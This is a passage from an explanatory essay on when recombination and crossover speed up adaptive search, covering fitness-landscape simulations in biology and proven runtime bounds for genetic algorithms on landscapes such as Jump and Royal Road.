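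However, recombination didn't lead the virus to a wider range of solutions. After 100 generations, the fittest genotypes from different runs were further apart with recombination than without it, but mainly because those populations had reached higher fitness. When the researchers compared populations at the same average fitness, recombination made little difference to how far apart they were. Recombination would have helped a search on this landscape find good genotypes sooner, but probably not more kinds of them.

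The fitness model accounts for only 54.8% of the variation in measured fitness, and it leaves out interactions among three or more mutations. Its estimates become unreliable far from the reference virus, so the simulations stopped at 100 generations. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about what happens once populations have been stuck on local peaks for a long time.

### A temporary advantage

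The simulations in *Multidimensional epistasis and the transitory advantage of sex* ran long enough to show both the benefit and the harm. They use the Rough Mount Fuji model, in which the landscape is a steady slope with random bumps. The fitness of a genotype is

w = cd + X,

where d is the number of changes from a poorly adapted starting genotype and c is the average gain per change. X is a random number drawn separately for each genotype, with an average of λ. If λ is zero the landscape is additive, and the larger λ is compared with c, the more rugged the landscape becomes.

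The main simulations use 16 sites, which gives 65,536 possible genotypes. Each population has about 2,000 members and gains about four new mutants per generation. Either every individual recombines in every generation, with each site coming from either parent at random, or none does. Each result is typically an average over a few thousand runs, each with a new landscape.

At first, the recombining populations have slightly lower average fitness, because recombination scatters them over many genotypes, some of them poor. Their fitness then rises faster as they combine helpful mutations from different individuals. Unless the landscape is too rugged, they overtake the non-recombining populations. Later their fitness levels off, while the non-recombining populations keep improving slowly and eventually pass them.

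Part of the loss is recombination load, the reduction in average fitness from breaking up good combinations. It appears even on an additive landscape, where both kinds of population reach the top but the recombining one has a few more individuals just below it. The gap is tiny there but much larger on rugged landscapes, because recombining populations get trapped on local peaks.

The trap works the same way as the two-site valley. When almost all members of a population have the peak genotype, a fitter mutant on the far side of the valley has to mate with the peak type, and many of its offspring land in the valley. The researchers counted a population as trapped when 70% of its members had the genotype of a local peak, and as escaped when that share fell below 50%. Over 500 generations, escapes became much rarer as the recombining share of the population approached 100%.

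An intermediate amount of recombination gave more escapes than none in populations of 4,000, but not in populations of 1,000. The result in the larger populations fits the optimum that Weissman and colleagues found for two sites. Even in those populations, despite the extra escapes, an intermediate amount was not the best choice at any point in the run.

The study also tracked the fittest individual in each population, which is closer to what a tester wants to know. On this measure, recombining populations were ahead almost from the beginning and did not show the early dip seen in the average.

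But the lead in best individuals was temporary too. After a long time, the best individuals were worse in populations with high recombination rates, so looking only at the top score doesn't avoid the trap. A search for failures is still a little different, because this comparison measures the best fitness at a given time, not how long a population takes to reach one particular rare genotype.

### Why the simulations disagree

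The simulations differ in where the populations start, how large they are and when the researchers compare them.

| Landscape | Starting point | Population | Comparison | Effect of recombination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mould, 5 sites | All five harmful mutations | Finite and infinite | Fitness over time and time to reach the top | Usually harmful |
| 4 sites with low-fitness genotypes | Least fit genotype | Infinite | Time for the best genotype to take over | Usually slower |
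| 4 sites with low-fitness genotypes | Least fit genotype | Finite | Time for the best genotype to take over | Usually faster |
| HIV-1 | Reference virus | Finite | Average fitness after 100 generations | Helpful |
| Rough Mount Fuji, 16 sites | Poorly adapted genotype | About 2,000 in the main runs | Average and best fitness over time | Helpful, then harmful |

Whether recombination appears to help can depend solely on when the runs are compared. On a moderately rugged Mount Fuji landscape, it appears helpful early in the runs but harmful later in the same runs. The HIV-1 simulations ended while the virus was still adapting, so their result is an early comparison and doesn't contradict the later disadvantage on other landscapes.

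Starting fitness affects how far a population has to climb, and so how much recombination can speed it up. The populations on the first mould landscape started with very low fitness, but their first local peak was only one mutation away. They had almost no chance to combine helpful mutations before they needed to escape that peak. The mould researchers suggest that landscapes may also be smoother at low fitness, citing a protein study that found ruggedness only above a certain fitness level. If this is common, recombination should be most useful to populations that are still poorly adapted and have a long way to climb.

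Populations climb less far on rugged landscapes before they get stuck. On the Mount Fuji landscapes, the temporary advantage shrank as λ increased. *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) describes an extreme case in which changing any site alters the effects of changes at all the others. In that case, a population that acquires mutations one at a time, without recombination, would gain only about 17 helpful mutations before it got stuck, even with 5,000,000 sites in its genome. On a nearly additive landscape, by contrast, the distance a population climbs before getting stuck grows roughly in proportion to the number of sites.

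A larger supply of mutations increased the advantage of recombination on the smoother Mount Fuji landscapes but reduced it on more rugged ones. This may be because more mutants give the population more chances to find a very fit genotype early. On a rugged landscape, that genotype is often a local peak, and a recombining population then stays there, where further variation does little to help it.

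A very small population gives recombination little to combine, as on additive landscapes. But recombination is also less useful in a population large enough to contain every genotype already, and escaping from a local peak by chance becomes harder. Infinite populations still gained a temporary advantage from recombination on the less rugged Mount Fuji landscapes, so besides finding new genotypes, it must also have helped existing good ones become common.

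The amount of recombination probably explains some of the remaining disagreement. The four-site study used low rates and transferred one site at a time, while the main Mount Fuji simulations mixed whole genomes in every generation. The four-site study's method leaves most of a good combination in place, so a population should escape from a local peak more easily.

A changing landscape can make the temporary advantage permanent. When the researchers redrew the Mount Fuji landscape at random intervals, recombining populations stayed ahead as long as the changes came often enough. The advantage was largest when the landscape changed at about the time a population would otherwise have stopped climbing and become trapped. A tester can't usually change the landscape, but could restart the search from a new population when the best score stops improving. This should keep the search in the phase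 where crossover helps for more of the time, although the simulations didn't test restarts.

Simple measurements of a landscape may not be enough to predict whether it favours recombination. Moradigaravand and Engelstädter calculated how far fitness departed from a straight line as helpful mutations accumulated, which is a common summary of epistasis. For infinite populations on landscapes with six low-fitness genotypes, this number did not correlate with the effect of recombination. Three landscapes had the same value, yet recombination sped up adaptation on one, slowed it on another and had no effect on the third. The positions of the low-fitness genotypes mattered more than the average strength of the interactions. Recombination may keep its advantage indefinitely if all the interactions are inside modules that it leaves intact.

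## When can sexual populations reach peaks that asexual ones cannot?

Recombination traps a population on a local peak by breaking up the combinations it needs to escape. It does much less damage if interacting sites are close together on the genome, because children then usually inherit them as a block. Watson, Weinreich and Wakeley (2011), in *Genome structure and the benefit of sex*, argue that sex can then do more than speed up the search. On landscapes made of such blocks, their sexual populations reliably reached high peaks that were "essentially unevolvable for asexuals".

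### Valleys inside a gene

A module is a group of sites that interact strongly with each other and weakly with the rest. In this model each gene is a module. The letters of a gene jointly determine the shape of one protein, so the effect of changing one letter depends heavily on the gene's other letters and much less on the letters of other genes. Mutation changes one letter at a time and has to cross any valley inside the gene, but recombination can skip the valley by replacing the whole gene with another version.

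The valley column of the earlier table can serve as a module with two sites. Version 00 scores 10, version 10 scores 8, version 01 scores 7 and version 11 scores 15. Suppose a change in the environment has left every individual with version 10. A mutation to either 00 or 11 raises fitness, so some lineages move to 00 and others to 11. A lineage that reaches 00 is stuck there, because both of its neighbours score lower.

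In a genome with two of these modules, whose scores add, some lineages get stuck at 1100 and some at 0011, each with a score of 25. If these two types mate and the cut falls between the modules, one child is 1111, with a score of 30, and the other is 0000, with a score of 20. Both children are at local peaks. When modules contribute independently and every cut falls between them, parents at local peaks always have children at local peaks, because each module a child inherits is already at a peak of its own.

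This goes further than the Fisher–Muller effect. On an additive landscape, an asexual lineage that lacks a good mutation only has to wait for it. An earlier paper by the same three authors, *Effects of Intra-gene Fitness Interactions on the Benefit of Sexual Recombination*, points out that a lineage stuck on a poor version of a gene may never reach the better one through one beneficial mutation at a time. This benefit of recombination doesn't require interaction between genes.

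### Ten modules

With two modules, some asexual lineages reach 1111 by chance, but the probability of this falls quickly as modules are added. Suppose there are ten modules, and the good version of each occurs in 10% of individuals, independently of the others. A random individual has all ten good versions with probability 10⁻¹⁰. In a population of 1,000, the best individual probably has five. Yet about 100 individuals carry each good version, so the population as a whole contains all ten.

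Without recombination, the population would lose about half of the good versions to clonal interference. With recombination that keeps modules whole, each module behaves like a single gene in MacKay's model. His formula predicts that the good versions take over in about 13 generations, or 26,000 evaluations at 2,000 children per generation. The formula is only approximate for ten genes, but even if the true number were many times higher, it would still be far below ten billion random draws.

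How well mutation does compared with crossover depends on the width of the valleys. The table assumes that the good and bad versions of a module differ at every site and that every version in between is worse than both. The mutation-only search starts from a candidate with five good modules and keeps mutating its best candidate, changing one site per child on average. The last column gives the supply of good versions if a search with crossover started from random strings.

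| Sites per module | Children needed by mutation alone | Carriers of each good version among 1,000 random strings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 2,000 | 250 |
| 3 | About 150,000 | 125 |
| 5 | About 1.8 billion | 31 |
| 10 | About 6 × 10²⁰ | 1 |

With two sites per module, mutation is faster than crossover. With five, mutation is far too slow, and even raising the mutation rate to five changes per child only lowers the figure to about 26 million. With ten, crossover has trouble too, because each good version has a 38% chance of being absent from the starting population, and crossover can only copy versions that are present.

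A tester who knows where the modules are could instead pick one at random and rewrite all of it. With five sites per module, this kind of mutation would finish in about 730 children, far fewer than crossover needs. So part of crossover's benefit comes from changing a whole module at once, which doesn't require a second parent. Random rewriting stops working when modules are large, since a random string the length of a gene almost never makes a working protein. Crossover takes its modules from other lineages, where selection has already improved them. The case for crossover is therefore strongest when modules are too large to guess but can still be improved step by step.

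Watson and colleagues give two limits on their result. If the versions of a gene differ at only one site, a single mutation can do what recombination does. In a well-mixed population, individuals tend to end up on the same peak even when there are several, so recombination has almost nothing to combine. The advantage of recombination was strong in populations divided into groups, which kept more variety.

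Where the cuts fall also matters. Ten modules of five sites make a string of 50, with 49 places to cut. Only nine of those lie between modules, but a single cut can damage at most one module. If the child instead takes each site from either parent at random, a good module that differs from the other parent's at all five sites survives in one child in 32, rather than one in two. Watson and colleagues argue that real genomes keep modules together in this way because the interacting letters of a gene are next to each other.

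An algorithm has this protection only if its designer arranges the genotype suitably. *Sex as an Algorithm*, a review of evolution from a computer science viewpoint, gives the route of a travelling salesman as a difficult case. A route is easy to mutate by changing two or three of its legs, but there is no obvious way to recombine two routes.

### Joining two peaks

*Recombination and Peak Jumping* (Crona, 2014) describes a jump between peaks that needs only four sites. Each single mutation from 0000 raises fitness. The double mutants 1100 and 0011 are fitter still, and 1111 is the fittest of all. The other eight genotypes are less fit than 0000. An asexual population climbs to 1100 or 0011 and then needs two mutations at once to reach 1111.

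If the population contains both peaks, 1100 and 0011, their carriers can mate. When each site is inherited from either parent at random, one child in 16 is 1111, and half of the children have one of the unfit genotypes. Crossover at the midpoint always produces one 1111 child and one 0000 child.

In a two-site valley, the parents that could produce the double mutant are unfit and therefore rare. Crona describes this as combining "rare and rare", and the four-site case as combining "abundant and abundant". No two-site landscape allows the second kind of combination, so studies of two-site valleys would miss it.

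The four-site landscape isn't modular in Watson's sense. The third mutation is helpful alone but harmful in 1100, so the two halves interact strongly. The example shows that recombination can join peaks even without independent modules, but only if the combined genotype happens to be fit. If 1111 had been as unfit as 1110, crossing the two peaks would have achieved nothing.

The new genotype also has to survive further mating. Crona proves that its share should grow if the proportion of individuals that recombine in each generation is below

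(w₁ − w₂) / (w₁ + w₂),

where w₁ is the highest fitness and w₂ the second highest. If 1111 has a fitness of 20 and the next best genotypes have 15, the limit is one-seventh, or about 14%. This is a cautious limit. In simulations of a similar landscape with three sites, the best genotype took over at a wide range of rates and failed only when nearly everyone recombined.

Crona's evidence from nature comes from TEM, a family of bacterial enzymes that break down antibiotics. One variant, TEM-50, differs from the original by four mutations. Of the 16 possible combinations of these mutations, doctors have found eight in patients, and they are the eight that would be fit in Crona's example. None of the eight is a triple mutant. But a genotype can be missing from clinical samples for reasons other than low fitness, and the match doesn't show that recombination produced TEM-50.

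Crona also argues that rare, extreme benefits like this may matter more than whether recombination speeds up adaptation on most landscapes. That seems right for a tester looking for a few failures that other methods miss, although they would still want to know how common landscapes with such benefits are.

### Are the highest peaks close together?

The biologist Stuart Kauffman studied this question with a model in which the amount of interaction between sites can be adjusted. A genotype has N sites, and each site's contribution to fitness depends on its own letter and the letters at K other sites. If each site holds one of two letters, these K + 1 sites have 2ᴷ⁺¹ possible settings. The model gives each setting a random contribution between 0 and 1, and fitness is the average of the N contributions.

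If K is 0, the landscape is additive and has one peak. If K is N − 1, changing any site gives every site a new random fitness contribution, so neighbouring genotypes have unrelated fitnesses. Each genotype is then a local peak with probability 1/(N + 1), which gives about 3,900 peaks for 16 sites.

Drossel writes in *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* that the highest peaks are close together when K is small, and become lower and further apart as K grows. Kauffman found that recombination helped populations find higher peaks only when K was small enough for the peaks to cluster. This makes sense because a child keeps every site on which its parents agree, so if the parents are on neighbouring high peaks, the child usually lands in the same good region. At the maximum K, a child's fitness is unrelated to its parents' fitness unless it is a copy of one of them.

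A modular landscape is an NK landscape in which each site interacts only with the others in its block. Its peaks can be scattered widely, but the highest ones must share most of their good modules. In the ten-module example, two peaks with nine good modules each differ in at most two modules. So the highest peaks of a modular landscape should be closer together than its ordinary ones.

The reverse doesn't follow, because high peaks should also cluster near the top of a Mount Fuji landscape, where recombination helped only for a while. Srivastava and colleagues report that in long genotypes with a small, fixed K, uphill paths between distant genotypes almost always disappear, because small groups of sites contain valleys that no change elsewhere can remove. Recombination may be able to carry a whole group across such a valley at once, as it does with Watson's genes, but only if the group's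 sites are inherited together.

Biologists can now test whether peaks cluster in real landscapes. Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2026), in *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, studied the short stretches of DNA that three regulatory proteins attach to. For each protein they varied eight letters of the site, which gives 65,536 possible sequences, and measured how strongly 31,975 to 43,222 of them repressed a gene. The landscapes had 2,154, 2,312 and 2,453 peaks, about as many as when the team shuffled the measurements. The average distance between peaks was within 0.1 mutations of the average distance between randomly chosen sequences. High peaks, those stronger than a natural reference site, were just as scattered.

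The team's earlier study, *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor TetR* (Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner, 2024), gave a different result for another bacterial protein. The TetR landscape had 2,092 peaks, which were again about as far apart as random sequences (5.59 mutations against 5.5). But the 58 highest peaks were only 3.86 mutations apart on average, compared with 5.46 for an equal number of random sequences. By Kauffman's rule, recombination should have a better chance of helping on this landscape than on the other three.

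We can learn little about whole genomes from that comparison, because each of the four landscapes covers only eight letters within a single binding site. In Watson's terms, each one is the inside of a module, where recombination rarely cuts and strong interactions are expected. The landscapes can't show whether different binding sites interact only weakly with each other, which the model also assumes. The measurements are also incomplete, especially for TetR, where the landscape includes only 27% of the possible sequences. A sequence can look like a peak because a fitter neighbour is missing, although the team found no strong sign of sampling bias.

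The measurements support one part of Watson's argument. When Westmann and colleagues simulated adaptation without recombination on the three newer landscapes, only 10% to 15% of populations reached a high peak. The rest got stuck on lower peaks, and populations with the same starting sequence often ended up on different ones. If a genome had ten such sites that contributed independently to fitness, the good version of each site could end up in about a tenth of the populations, much as in the ten-module example.

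### Genes that mix well

In Watson's model, a good version of a gene is good whatever the other genes are. Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2008) concluded that when this isn't true, sex favours versions that do well in many different combinations, an ability they call mixability. *The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution* (Vasylenko, Feldman and Livnat, 2020) defines a version's mixability as the average fitness of all the genotypes that carry it, with each genotype counted once.

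Christos Papadimitriou illustrates the idea with a table that the blog post *Evolution* (2014) reproduces. Gene A has four versions and gene B has five, and each number is the fitness of one combination. The averages are added here.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3.6 |
| A2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 2.0 |
| A3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2.0 |
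| A4 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Average | 1.75 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 4.75 | 2.75 | 2.65 |

Without sex, the best combination, A4 with B2, takes over. With sex, A4 keeps getting new partners and does badly with most of them, while A1 is a good mixer that does reasonably well with all of them. Simons Foundation's *Why Sex* (2010) shows the same contrast in a simulation, where the fittest genotype wins without sex and two good mixers win with it. Livnat, Papadimitriou and Feldman later derived the difference mathematically for a simple case in *An analytical contrast between fitness maximization and selection for mixability*.

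In this table, A1's success doesn't last. *Sex as an Algorithm* explains that when selection is weak, each version spreads at a rate that depends on its average fitness with the partners currently available. Suppose each point in the table is worth 1% more offspring and all versions start equally common. A1 then rises from 25% of the population to a maximum of about 41% in just under 120 generations. But B4 spreads even faster, and A2 does better with B4 than A1 does, so A2 overtakes A1 after about 140 generations. The population ends up with A2 and B4, which score 7, and the best combination, which scores 8, disappears. This fits Livnat and colleagues' finding that selection for mixability acts during the transient phase, before the population settles.

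The outcome also depends on the strength of selection. If the number of offspring is proportional to the score, so that a combination scoring 8 has twice as many as one scoring 4, then A4 and B2 take over even when the genes mix freely. In an algorithm that keeps the better half of its candidates, a rare combination of two parts stays about as common under free mixing, while a rare combination of three parts halves in number each generation.

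Favouring gene versions that do well in many combinations helps because a small population can provide a lot of information about combinations it has never contained. Vasylenko and colleagues simulated one generation of 2,000 individuals with up to 20 sites and random fitnesses. With 16 sites, the population contained 4.3% of the possible genotypes. When one version's average fitness was only 1.1% higher than the other's, it became more common in 58% of the trials. In runs without chance differences in reproduction, the better version became more common 98% to 100% of the time when its average fitness was at least 8% higher. Recombination makes this possible by combining each version with an almost random sample of versions at the other sites.

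Recombination is useful to a tester if a failure is built from parts that each raise the score in most settings. It is much less useful if the failure depends on one exact combination. With only 20 combinations, A4 and B2 would meet almost immediately, and the tester needs to record the failure only once. But suppose a failure needs ten specific parts, each present in 10% of the candidates, and anything less than the full set scores nothing. Selection then cannot favor candidates that have some of the parts. Crossover only reshuffles the parts, so each child has the same 10⁻¹⁰ chance of having all ten as a random draw. In the ten-module example, 26,000 evaluations were enough only because every good module raised the score by itself.

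The chance of combining all ten parts in one child is even lower if each part reduces the score on its own. Selection then makes the parts rarer, and if each falls from 10% to 5% of the population, that chance falls by a factor of about 1,000. Selection would remove these parts from an asexual population too. But if an asexual lineage happened to have several that worked well together, it would pass them on as a set, whereas frequent crossover would tend to separate them.

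A theorem by Livnat, Papadimitriou and three other computer scientists shows how much depends on the starting point. As *Evolution* describes it, each individual is a string of n zeros and ones, and those that satisfy some condition have a small advantage ε. The genes mix completely in every generation. For conditions that an extra 1 can never break, the share of the population that satisfies the condition after t generations is at least

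1 − (n/t) × (1 + ε)/(εp₀),

where p₀ is the share that satisfied it at the start. So even a trait that needs many genes will eventually spread to almost everyone. But for ten required parts at 10% each and an advantage of 10%, the formula guarantees that half the population has the trait only after about 2 × 10¹² generations. The real time could be shorter, since this is only a guarantee. The theorem's authors themselves say that it isn't relevant to finding solutions when p₀ is very small.

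## What has been proved about crossover in genetic algorithms?

Researchers who study genetic algorithms can choose the landscape and count every evaluation, so they can prove things about crossover that biologists can't easily test. They have proved that crossover can get a search across a wide fitness valley far sooner than mutation. But most of these proofs concern a single artificial landscape, and the speedup is small on landscapes where every step toward the optimum raises fitness.

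### Building blocks and the Royal Road

In 1975 John Holland, one of the inventors of genetic algorithms, proposed the building-block hypothesis to explain how they work. Under this hypothesis, selection first spreads short groups of letters that raise fitness on their own, and crossover then joins them into larger groups that raise it further. The ten-module example works this way.

Holland later helped design landscapes on which crossover ought to do well. In *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, Mitchell, Forrest and Holland proposed studying the algorithms on landscapes with known features. The simplest Royal Road landscape has 64 sites in eight blocks of eight. A block adds 8 points if all its letters are 1s and nothing otherwise, so the all-1s string scores 64.

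In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest compared a genetic algorithm with three hill climbers on this landscape. A hill climber keeps a single candidate and changes it only by mutation. The most successful one flipped one random letter at a time and kept the result unless the score fell. Over 200 runs, it took an average of 6,179 evaluations to find the all-1s string, while the genetic algorithm took 61,334. The other two hill climbers never found it within 256,000 evaluations.

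Accepting ties probably made the difference between the hill climbers, because most single changes on this landscape leave the score the same. A climber that accepts them can wander until a block happens to be complete. With only one block to work on, this takes about 301 evaluations. With eight blocks, more and more mutations land in blocks that are already finished, and the expected total is

301 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 6,550.

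Hitchhiking slowed the genetic algorithm. When one string completed a block, its descendants quickly filled the population, and the 0s elsewhere in that string spread with them. Crossover then had fewer 1s to combine in the other blocks.

Mitchell and colleagues also calculated how fast a genetic algorithm could be without this problem. Their idealized version draws a new random string each time and copies any complete block in it into a saved string. It needs only about 700 evaluations, because each random string has a 1 in 256 chance of completing each of the eight blocks. No real algorithm can do this, because recognizing a complete block requires knowing in advance which letters form it.

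### A gap of four letters

Most of the later theorems are about a landscape called Jump. Fitness rises with the number of 1s, except for a valley just below the top. For strings of n letters and a gap of k, the fitness is

- k + (number of 1s), if the string has at most n − k 1s or consists entirely of 1s
- n − (number of 1s), otherwise.

When n = 100 and k = 4, a string with 96 1s scores 100. Strings with 97, 98 and 99 1s score only 3, 2 and 1, and the all-1s string scores 104. Each of the 3.9 million strings with exactly 96 1s is a local peak, and a search reaches one of them easily.

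Standard mutation flips each letter with probability 1/n. To get from a local peak to the top, it has to flip all four 0s and leave the other 96 letters unchanged. The chance of this is (1/100)⁴ × (99/100)⁹⁶, or about 1 in 262 million. Each extra 0 multiplies the expected number of evaluations by about n, so mutation alone needs on the order of nᵏ evaluations.

A mutation rate of 4% per letter lowers the average to about 20 million evaluations, and flipping exactly four random letters in every mutation lowers it to 3.9 million. Random changes to a local peak can't do much better than that, because every set of four letters is equally likely to be the right one.

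Crossover can do better because different peaks have their 0s in different places. Two peaks with no 0s in common differ at eight sites, and one parent has a 1 at each of them. If a child takes each site from either parent at random, it gets all eight 1s with probability 1/256 (1/4ᵏ for k = 4). Mutation usually follows crossover and can spoil the result, so it takes about 650 children on average to produce one that succeeds. If the parents share some 0s, mutation has to change those to 1s, and the number of children needed rises steeply.

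| 0s that the parents share | Sites where they differ | Average number of children needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 262 million |
| 3 | 2 | 10.4 million |
| 2 | 4 | 410,000 |
| 1 | 6 | 16,000 |
| 0 | 8 | 650 |

If the population were a random sample of the local peaks, 85% of pairs would share no 0s. But the members of a real population are usually closely related, and may all be copies of the same peak. So to prove that crossover helps, theorists have to show that the population spreads out.

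### What the theorems guarantee

Most of the theorems are about a simple algorithm that makes one child at a time and then removes the worst member of the population, breaking ties at random. They give upper bounds of the form "at most a constant times n³ once n is large", usually without specifying the constant.

Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener proved the first such result in 2002. They showed that crossing the gap takes about 4ᵏ crossovers, plus a number of evaluations that grows only as a power of n. However, the proof works only if crossover is extremely rare, so that mutation has time to scatter the population over many peaks. With n = 100 and k = 4, crossover would have to produce fewer than one child in 400. Most practical algorithms use it far more often.

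*Escaping Local Optima using Crossover with Emergent or Reinforced Diversity* (Dang, Friedrich and colleagues, 2018; parts first appeared in 2016) proved a weaker limit for an algorithm that uses crossover for every child. It showed that crossover and mutation together can produce new peaks quickly. For example, parents that differ at two sites often have a child with 97 1s. Mutation then has about a 36% chance of flipping exactly one of those 1s, which puts the child back on a peak, usually a new one.

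Doerr, Echarghaoui and colleagues (2023), in *Lasting Diversity and Superior Runtime Guarantees for the (μ+1) Genetic Algorithm*, showed that this variety lasts much longer than earlier proofs established, even in small populations. But both results rely on parents that differ at only two sites, so they guarantee a speedup of only about a factor of n.

To get close to 4ᵏ, an algorithm needs parents that are much further apart. One of Dang and colleagues' versions changes only how ties for worst are broken, dropping the candidate whose removal leaves the rest most spread out. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) collects results showing that just removing duplicates doesn't lower the limit below about nᵏ⁻¹. Theorists have also shown that a modified version of the standard algorithm reaches almost perfect variety without a special rule for ties, if the population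 is large and crossover isn't too frequent.

Another option is to change which candidates mate. Opris and Antipov (2026), in *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms*, regularly cross the two most distant members of the population. Mutation occasionally produces a pair that is further apart than any before it. Crossover then makes more pairs at that distance, so the population is unlikely to lose them all by chance before mutation increases the distance again. They note that the best proven limit for the standard algorithm, with a constant crossover rate and no special measure for diversity, is still about nᵏ⁻¹. They also cite a proof that no algorithm can beat the order of 4ᵏ if it always keeps its best candidates and makes each child by standard mutation, with or without first mixing two parents site by site.

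Antipov, Doerr and Karavaev (2021), in *A Rigorous Runtime Analysis of the (1+(λ,λ)) GA on Jump Functions*, analyze an algorithm that keeps only one candidate and uses crossover for repairs. With their recommended settings for n = 100 and k = 4, one round goes as follows.

1. Make 625 mutants of the candidate, each with about 20 letters flipped.
2. Keep the best mutant. If any mutant has flipped all four 0s, it will be this one, although it has usually damaged about 16 1s as well.
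3. Cross this mutant with the original 625 times, taking each letter from the mutant with a probability of 20%. A lucky child takes the four useful changes and none of the harmful ones.

The second parent here is a damaged copy of the first, so the benefit doesn't come from joining separate lineages.

The table compares the guarantees. The last column evaluates each formula at n = 100 and k = 4, using natural logarithms and ignoring constants, so it shows only rough orders of magnitude.

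| Algorithm | Main conditions | Limit on evaluations | n = 100, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation alone | Flip rate 1/n | nᵏ | 100 million |
| Standard, Dang and colleagues | Population of about n, crossover for every child | nᵏ⁻¹ log n | 4.6 million |
| Standard, Doerr and colleagues | Population between about log n and n/log n, k at least 3 | nᵏ⁻¹ | 1 million |
| Modified standard version | Population at least about kn, crossover for at most about one child in k | population × n log k + 4ᵏ/(crossover rate) | 56,000, with a population of 400 and a rate of 25% |
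| Ties broken for distance, Dang and colleagues | Small fixed population, k at most n/8, some children made by mutation alone | n log n + nk log k + 4ᵏ | 1,300 |
| Most distant parents, Opris and Antipov | Population of about 4ᵏ log n, k at most n/3 | k4ᵏn log n | 470,000 |
| Crossover as repair, Antipov and colleagues | Start at a local peak, k at most n/4, tuned settings | (√(n/k))ᵏ × a factor exponential in k | 625 × the factor |

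The missing constants can be large. For the repair algorithm, direct calculation shows that about 1.3% of rounds succeed. Each round uses 1,250 evaluations, so crossing the gap takes roughly 95,000 evaluations, not 625. *Asymptotical Analysis of the (1+(λ,λ)) GA Escape Time from Local Optima* (Eremeev and Topchii, 2026) tightens the exponential factor, but mainly for gaps that widen as n grows. The constants in Opris and Antipov's proof would require a population of about 190,000 for this example, even if every child came from the most distant pair. A much smaller population may work in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

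Some guarantees don't apply to strings of 100 letters. The compact genetic algorithm stores only the frequency of 1s at each site. At each step it draws two strings from these frequencies and shifts the frequencies slightly towards the better string, which resembles a population that mixes its genes completely. Doerr (2020) proved in *The Runtime of the Compact Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* that, for strings of n letters, the algorithm can find the top in about n log n evaluations if the gap k is at most (ln n)/20 − 1. For a gap of four, this guarantee covers only strings of at least e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, letters.

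The standard algorithm does much better in experiments than its guarantees. Dang and colleagues ran it with and without crossover on gaps of two and three, with strings of 50 to 300 letters. Crossover reduced the average number of evaluations by a factor of up to 10,000. With a gap of four, the number seemed to grow only in proportion to n, while the proven limit grows as n³.

### Why Jump suits crossover

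Jump's local peaks are all equally fit, so the population can spread over them without selection favoring any one peak. If one peak were slightly higher than the others, the descendants of individuals on it would tend to take over, and crossover would have little variation left to combine.

The peaks also surround the top, which is the all-1s string. Each peak has the right letter at 96 of its 100 sites, and their mistakes are mostly in different places. Choosing the most common letter at each site from three random peaks would therefore produce the all-1s string about 60% of the time. The local peaks of a language model's landscape probably don't indicate where its worst failure is nearly as clearly.

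Finally, combining the 1s of two peaks can only bring a child closer to the top. The children in between score badly, but a child with all the 1s is always the best possible string. Crona's example of two peaks that combine into a higher one also depends on the combination being fit, which most landscapes don't guarantee.

Antipov and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have criticized Jump's structure and proposed variants. They add that faster algorithms look more tailored to Jump. Doerr and Qu (2023), in *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II*, write that "a solid scientific proof for the usefulness of crossover" is still missing. They proved a further advantage for crossover on Jump and on a two-objective version of it, but they describe most other proven examples as specific to one problem or one algorithm.

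On some landscapes crossover does almost nothing. One example is LeadingOnes, where a string's fitness is the number of 1s before its first 0, so 1101 scores 2. *How Population Diversity Influences the Efficiency of Crossover* (2024) proves that, for the standard algorithm with a population well below √n, where n is the string length, the benefit of crossover shrinks towards zero as the strings get longer. Breaking ties in favour of diversity speeds up the search even with a population of two, but only by a constant factor.

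### Generations and evaluations

On an additive landscape, where fitness is the number of 1s, the proven speed-ups for the standard algorithm are also constant factors. The best that Doerr and colleagues review is at least 60% compared with not using crossover. The repair algorithm's speed-up grows slowly with the string length n, and Antipov and colleagues report a factor of at most about log n compared with many classic algorithms. MacKay estimates that 200 genes take 36 generations with recombination and about 200 without it, which suggests a much larger benefit than the standard algorithm's.

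But MacKay counted generations rather than evaluations. If each generation has 200 children, as in Potter's simulation, 36 generations take 7,200 evaluations and 200 generations take 40,000. A hill climber doesn't need a population. If it flips one random gene at a time and keeps the child unless it is worse, it takes 200 evaluations on average to fix the last bad gene, 100 to fix the one before that, and so on, for a total of about 1,040 to fix all 100 bad genes.

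Organisms in the same generation reproduce in parallel, so a larger population doesn't make a generation take longer. But a tester has to evaluate every child, so a larger population means more work per generation.

Suppose a failure needs two parts, A and B. In a driving test, A might be a wet road and B a pedestrian who steps out late. Each mutation completes a given missing part with a chance of 1 in 1,000, and the score rewards each part. (If it rewarded only the complete pair, neither method would have anything to build on.)

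A single lineage starts with neither part. It can gain either one first, so the first takes about 500 evaluations. The search keeps that candidate and mutates it until it gains the other part, which takes about 1,000 more, for a total of about 1,500.

A population that makes 100 children per generation and uses crossover also needs about 500 evaluations to find the first part. The second part can appear in any member, but each new child still has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing it, so finding it takes about another 1,000. If the parts are in different candidates, and a child takes each part from either parent at random, one child in four has both, which adds about four evaluations. Crossover therefore reduces the number of generations from 1,500 to 15 or 16, but the search still takes about 1,504 evaluations.

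A mutation-only search can also save these generations by making 100 children of its best candidate at once. Organisms can't do this, because a new mutation takes many generations to spread, so they benefit from the Fisher–Muller effect.

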